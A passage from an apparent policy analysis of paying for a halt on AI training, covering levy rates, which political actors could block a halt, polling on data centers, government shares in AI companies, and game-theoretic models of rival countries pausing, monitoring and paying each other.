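| What the levy pays for | Years of collection | Rate on $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scheme, one-year pause | 1 | 3.8% to 6.1% |
| Whole scheme, indefinite halt | 5 | 2.3% to 3.6% |
| Workers and county only, one-year pause | 1 | 0.75% |
| Workers and county only, indefinite halt | 5 | 0.4% |

The levy rates for the whole scheme are probably too low, because a campus that can earn $20 billion a year has equipment worth much more than $16.8 billion. If the equipment would have been worth $44 billion without a halt, an estimate based on B200 resale prices, the loss is $21 billion with an elasticity of 1, and the scheme costs about $8.8 billion. Paying for it over five years would take 8.8% of revenue. If inference revenue were only $7 billion a year, a one-year pause would need a levy of 11% to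 17%, even at the lower equipment value.

Chip owners would bear most of an early levy themselves, so the levy would mainly move money from those who bought after the cutoff to those who bought before it. A government could instead borrow to pay the owners and start collecting the levy after a few years. A levy of less than 1% from the first day would be enough to compensate workers and the county.

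Two other taxes would raise less than they might seem to. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* suggests a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centers use. At $5, a campus running all year would pay $44 million, slightly less than the county's grant in the first year. Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Goldman Sachs forecasts $661 billion of spending on AI computing equipment in 2027, so a 1% tax would raise $6.6 billion without a halt. If a halt cut orders by 73%, as in the earlier example of a recovering market, the tax would raise only $1.8 billion.

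## Which compensation deals could win political support

Even an affordable compensation scheme can fail if the people who could block a halt don't want what it offers. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the law, and if the president vetoed it, two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override him. A worldwide halt would also need China's agreement. Companies, unions and U.S. states can't veto a halt, but they can lobby, file lawsuits and campaign against legislators.

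### Who could block a halt

President Trump was the biggest obstacle to such deals in autumn 2026. In September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said of the warnings about AI (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He called efforts to slow AI politically motivated or a Chinese scheme (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026) and described data centers as the oil of the next 20 to 25 years (Guancha, *黄仁勋峰会现场接到特朗普电话，当场打开免提* ["Jensen Huang takes Trump's call on stage and puts it on speaker"], 2026). He did want suitable safety measures, but not ones that would stop an industry (ifeng Tech, *特朗普称AI减速是骗局，黄仁勋回应：您说得对*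 ["Trump calls the AI slowdown a hoax, and Huang replies that he is right"], 2026).

Paying chip owners would not address Trump's objections, because he doubts the danger and thinks China would gain from a halt. An agreement that also bound China might address the second objection. His term ends in January 2029, so a halt before then would require him to change his mind or many Republicans to vote against him.

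Huang agreed with Trump on the call. The next day he advised AI companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. He thought new regulation was unnecessary because worried companies could hold back their products or pause on their own. A company that did so would bear the whole cost, since it would have no takings claim for a voluntary stop.

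Nvidia sells chips rather than renting them out, so it would gain little from payments to chip owners for lost rent. It would gain much more from a deal like Plan A, under which companies keep buying chips.

AI developers support slower progress but not a halt. Hassabis said Amodei's September essay "points towards the right path forward", and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed more outside testing in an internal memo, according to Slashdot. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Those conditions concern competitors rather than money, so a rule that bound every rival, together with an exemption from antitrust law, might win more support from developers than a large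 payment would.

China's position is less clear. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that countries should work together to make it open and inclusive, according to Guancha. That would be consistent with an agreement to share models and computing power, but it doesn't commit China to anything.

The other groups have narrower interests:

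| Group | What a halt threatens | Offer most likely to win support | Problem with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | The American lead and investment | A verified agreement that binds China | Means little to a president who sees no danger |
| Chip makers | Future orders | Continued sales of chips for inference | More chips make a halt harder to police |
| Cloud companies | Rents and unfinished sites | Payments for lost rent | Unpopular with voters |
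| AI developers | Sales of new models | Limits on every rival | May shield them from competition |
| Lenders | Repayment | Guarantees for old loans | Looks like a bailout |
| Building unions | Well-paid work | Wage insurance and public projects, such as power lines | Projects may not be ready in time |
| Host states | Tax revenue | Grants to replace it | Some residents want fewer data centers anyway |
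| China | Its chance to catch up | Access to models, and inspections on both sides | Gives a rival more computing power |

### The November votes and the polls

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. MacCarthy and Klaus also cite an estimate that 41% of planned data center capacity is in states that back a pause. The local results probably overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But in a Gallup poll published in May, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to ifeng Tech. About half of the opponents mentioned the use of water, power and other resources, and about a fifth mentioned higher bills and living costs.

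A training halt would do little about those complaints, because chips switched from training to inference use about as much electricity. Someone can also oppose a data center nearby but be happy to see it built in another state.

Polls about AI itself are more relevant to a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. The paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure, but that poll dates from 2023 and asked a different question. In it, 61% said that AI threatens humanity's future.

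None of these polls asked whether taxpayers should compensate the owners of AI chips. People who voted against a data center because of their electricity bills would probably say no. Under the scheme in the previous section, the largest hyperscalers would receive $32 billion to $128 billion, or about $240 to $970 for each American household. Wage insurance for 200,000 builders, at $10,000 a year for two years, would cost $4 billion, or about $30 a household. Legislators would find it much easier to defend paying the builders. Some payment to owners might be more acceptable in a law that helped workers and counties first.

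### Would waiting make a halt unaffordable?

If AI spending keeps growing, a halt might eventually become too expensive for any government. To test this, suppose the largest hyperscalers invest $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.6 trillion in 2028. As before, two-thirds of the money buys AI equipment that lasts five years, and a halt removes 12% to 47% of the equipment's value.

| | Halt at the end of 2026 | Halt at the end of 2028 |
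|---|---|---|
| Value of AI equipment | $670 billion | $1,870 billion |
| Loss caused by the halt | $80 billion to $320 billion | $220 billion to $880 billion |
| Cost of paying half, with no cutoff date | $40 billion to $160 billion | $110 billion to $440 billion |
| Cost of paying half, for equipment bought by the end of 2026 | $40 billion to $160 billion | $20 billion to $80 billion |

Even $440 billion is only about 1.3% of annual US GDP, and the government borrowed far more during the pandemic. With a cutoff date for eligibility, the cost falls by half because the eligible chips wear out, even as the value of the equipment almost triples.

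Waiting makes a halt harder to pass, which is a better reason to fear delay than the size of the compensation bill. By the end of 2028, 81% of the equipment's value would fall outside the cutoff, and its owners would press Congress to move the date. More counties would depend on taxes from data centers, and a sudden drop in investment would do more damage to the economy. Gan finds that more computing power would also shorten the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret training.

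### Would a pause reward the leading companies?

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics say a slowdown could strengthen the leading developers just as others are trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. The investor Michael Burry also called the developers' appeals for a slowdown self-serving, but he thinks established companies benefit from fast competition instead.

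Who benefits depends on where governments set the limit. Suppose the leading developer earns $10 billion a year from its best model. If competitors may train models up to the same level, they might catch up within a year and reduce the leader's profit to $4 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, its profits over three years would be worth about $15 billion today. If the limit is low enough to bar anyone from training an equally good model, the leader keeps earning $10 billion a year, and the three-year total is about $25 billion.

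The critics are therefore right about a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, at least for companies that already have strong models. Their argument is weaker for a limit at today's frontier. Chip makers would lose under either limit, however dominant they are. A government could reduce the leading AI companies' advantage by requiring them to license their models to competitors.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published other objections to a pause. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, August 2026) responds to a letter from Bernie Sanders asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. Londoño argues that attackers can make up for weaker models by using more people, so computer security teams need the best models to stay ahead. He also says a pause would stop medical breakthroughs, such as new treatments for drug-resistant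 infections. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, September 2026) argues that there are better solutions that don't shut down innovation.

Compensating chip owners would not address the objections of hospitals or security teams. A government could use some of the computing power freed by a halt to give both groups cheap access to existing models. They would still go without the newer models that the halt prevents, though under an effective worldwide halt, attackers would too.

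### Would government shares turn the state against a halt?

Sanders has also proposed that the government own shares in AI companies, and the White House and OpenAI have discussed government stakes. Supporters want the public to share in the profits. But if the government held 10% of Anthropic when the company was worth $2.2 trillion, a 69% fall in its value would cost the government about $150 billion. The prospect of such a loss might lead the government to protect the company, much as states that depended on tobacco payments asked a court to be more lenient with Philip Morris.

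But the government already has a large interest in these profits. Federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit, and a 10% stake would entitle the government to about 8 cents of what remains. Trump's arguments against a slowdown, which concern wealth, jobs and China, also don't depend on the government owning shares. So shares would probably add to the government's reluctance without being the main cause of it.

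How much government shares in AI companies added to opposition to a halt would depend on how the government used them. A 10% stake in companies worth $5 trillion, with dividends of 3% a year, would bring in $15 billion a year. If the government divided this among all Americans, each would get about $45 a year, and few people would fight a halt over that. A government that had borrowed against the shares or promised them to a pension fund would have much more to lose from a halt.

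A state that owns a company can also end up opposing another country's safety policy. Sweden's state-owned utility Vattenfall demanded billions in compensation after Germany decided to close nuclear plants.

The effect also depends on when the government gets the shares. If it bought them before a halt, it would lose money when the halt began. If it accepted them during a halt in return for compensation, their price would jump when training resumed, which would tempt the government to end the halt early. Putting the shares in an independent fund that had to sell them on a fixed schedule would reduce this temptation. The government would give up some influence over the companies, but it could still regulate them.

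### When restraint serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to ask when two rival countries would pause out of self-interest. In their model, each country either races toward superintelligence or pauses to put safety first. A country that pauses moves more slowly but can still get there first. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries, a figure based on surveys of experts.

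A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs each country C. If the other country wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when:

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

Here r is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal countries will race if C is below 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

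A country that is behind has more reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and C is 2. The formulas then give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.80; 0.20 | 0.31; 0.29 |
| Leader races | 0.52; −0.23 | 0.38; −0.13 |

The follower does better by racing, whatever the leader does. The leader then races too, and they end up with payoffs of 0.38 and −0.13, although each would have done better if both had paused.

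The paper does not consider payments, but they could change this result. If the leader pays the follower 0.10 while both pause, the leader's payoff from pausing becomes 0.70 and the follower's becomes 0.30. The follower then gets slightly more by pausing than by racing against a paused leader, and the leader still gets far more than it would in a race. They would still need to trust each other, because each would race if it expected the other to.

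But if winning were worth $10 trillion, a payment of a tenth of that would be $1 trillion, almost 200 times what governments pledged to the Multilateral Fund in 35 years. A promise to share the benefits later could replace the cash. If the loser could count on 30% of the benefits of a safe win, the minimum C at which the follower would pause would fall from 3.1 to 1.9, so in this example it would pause without any payment. But it is hard to see who could make a country with superintelligence keep that promise.

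The model also assumes that both countries accept C and the 15% risk as facts. A president who considers the danger a hoax would see little downside to racing.

Gan adds secret cheating and inspections. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each would pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating unattractive.

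Monitoring matters most between nearly equal countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's original cost, but they could reach an agreement at half that cost.

A payment can help when one country gains less from cooperation. Gan finds that the agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader would win half of the control in an open race, but only 10.8 months if it would win 55%. According to his formulas, a payment of 0.2 from the leader to the follower, for as long as both comply, would bring the agreement back to about 18.9 months. With a payment of 0.4, the leader would gain so little from cooperating that it would be tempted to cheat, and the two countries could not agree on enough monitoring to prevent it.

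Paying the follower in advance would not have the same effect, because it could take the money and then cheat.

### Why promises may not be believed

People who expect to lose from a halt would ask whether the government will really pay them. Suppose the owner of a data center campus expects to lose $8 billion and thinks lobbying has a 25% chance of stopping the halt. The most it should spend on lobbying is:

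chance of stopping the halt × (loss − payment it expects)

Without compensation, this comes to $2 billion. A promise to cover half the loss lowers it to $1 billion if the owner fully believes the promise, but only to $1.5 billion if the owner thinks there is an even chance of being paid. Partial compensation can therefore weaken an owner's opposition, but it won't turn the owner into a supporter.

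The owner would have good reasons to doubt that the payments would continue. One Congress can usually repeal what another has passed. During a long halt, chip owners and developers would also lose wealth and influence, so a later government could cut their payments with little political risk. Tobacco growers faced a similar threat in 2013, when the White House budget office tried to reduce their last installment. An owner might therefore prefer to fight the halt while it still has money and allies.

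The government could remove most of this doubt by giving owners Treasury bonds on the first day of the halt. A later Congress could not cancel those payments without defaulting on the national debt. But the amount would be fixed, making it less accurate than yearly payments, which require owners to trust future governments. As a compromise, the government could put bonds in a trust that releases them each year according to a formula and returns any surplus to the government.

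Contracts would also help. Germany's lignite companies gave up their right to sue in return for payments set out in a contract, and an American court could enforce a similar agreement. The government could offer better terms to companies that signed before Congress voted, which would give them a reason to stop lobbying. But paying companies for political support would look bad and might encourage other industries to oppose reforms until they were paid too.

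Owners who bought chips after the cutoff date might instead doubt that the government would refuse to pay them, especially if they owned most of the equipment. A government could make its refusal more believable by requiring buyers to acknowledge the cutoff when they register new chips.

Threats between countries also have to be believable. Gan's agreement works only if a country that catches its rival cheating would restart its own training. If a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project's figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower would know it. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

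The leader could instead threaten to stop paying the follower. That threat would be easier to believe, because carrying it out would save the leader money without adding to the danger. It would deter cheating only if the follower valued the remaining payments more than the lead it hoped to gain.
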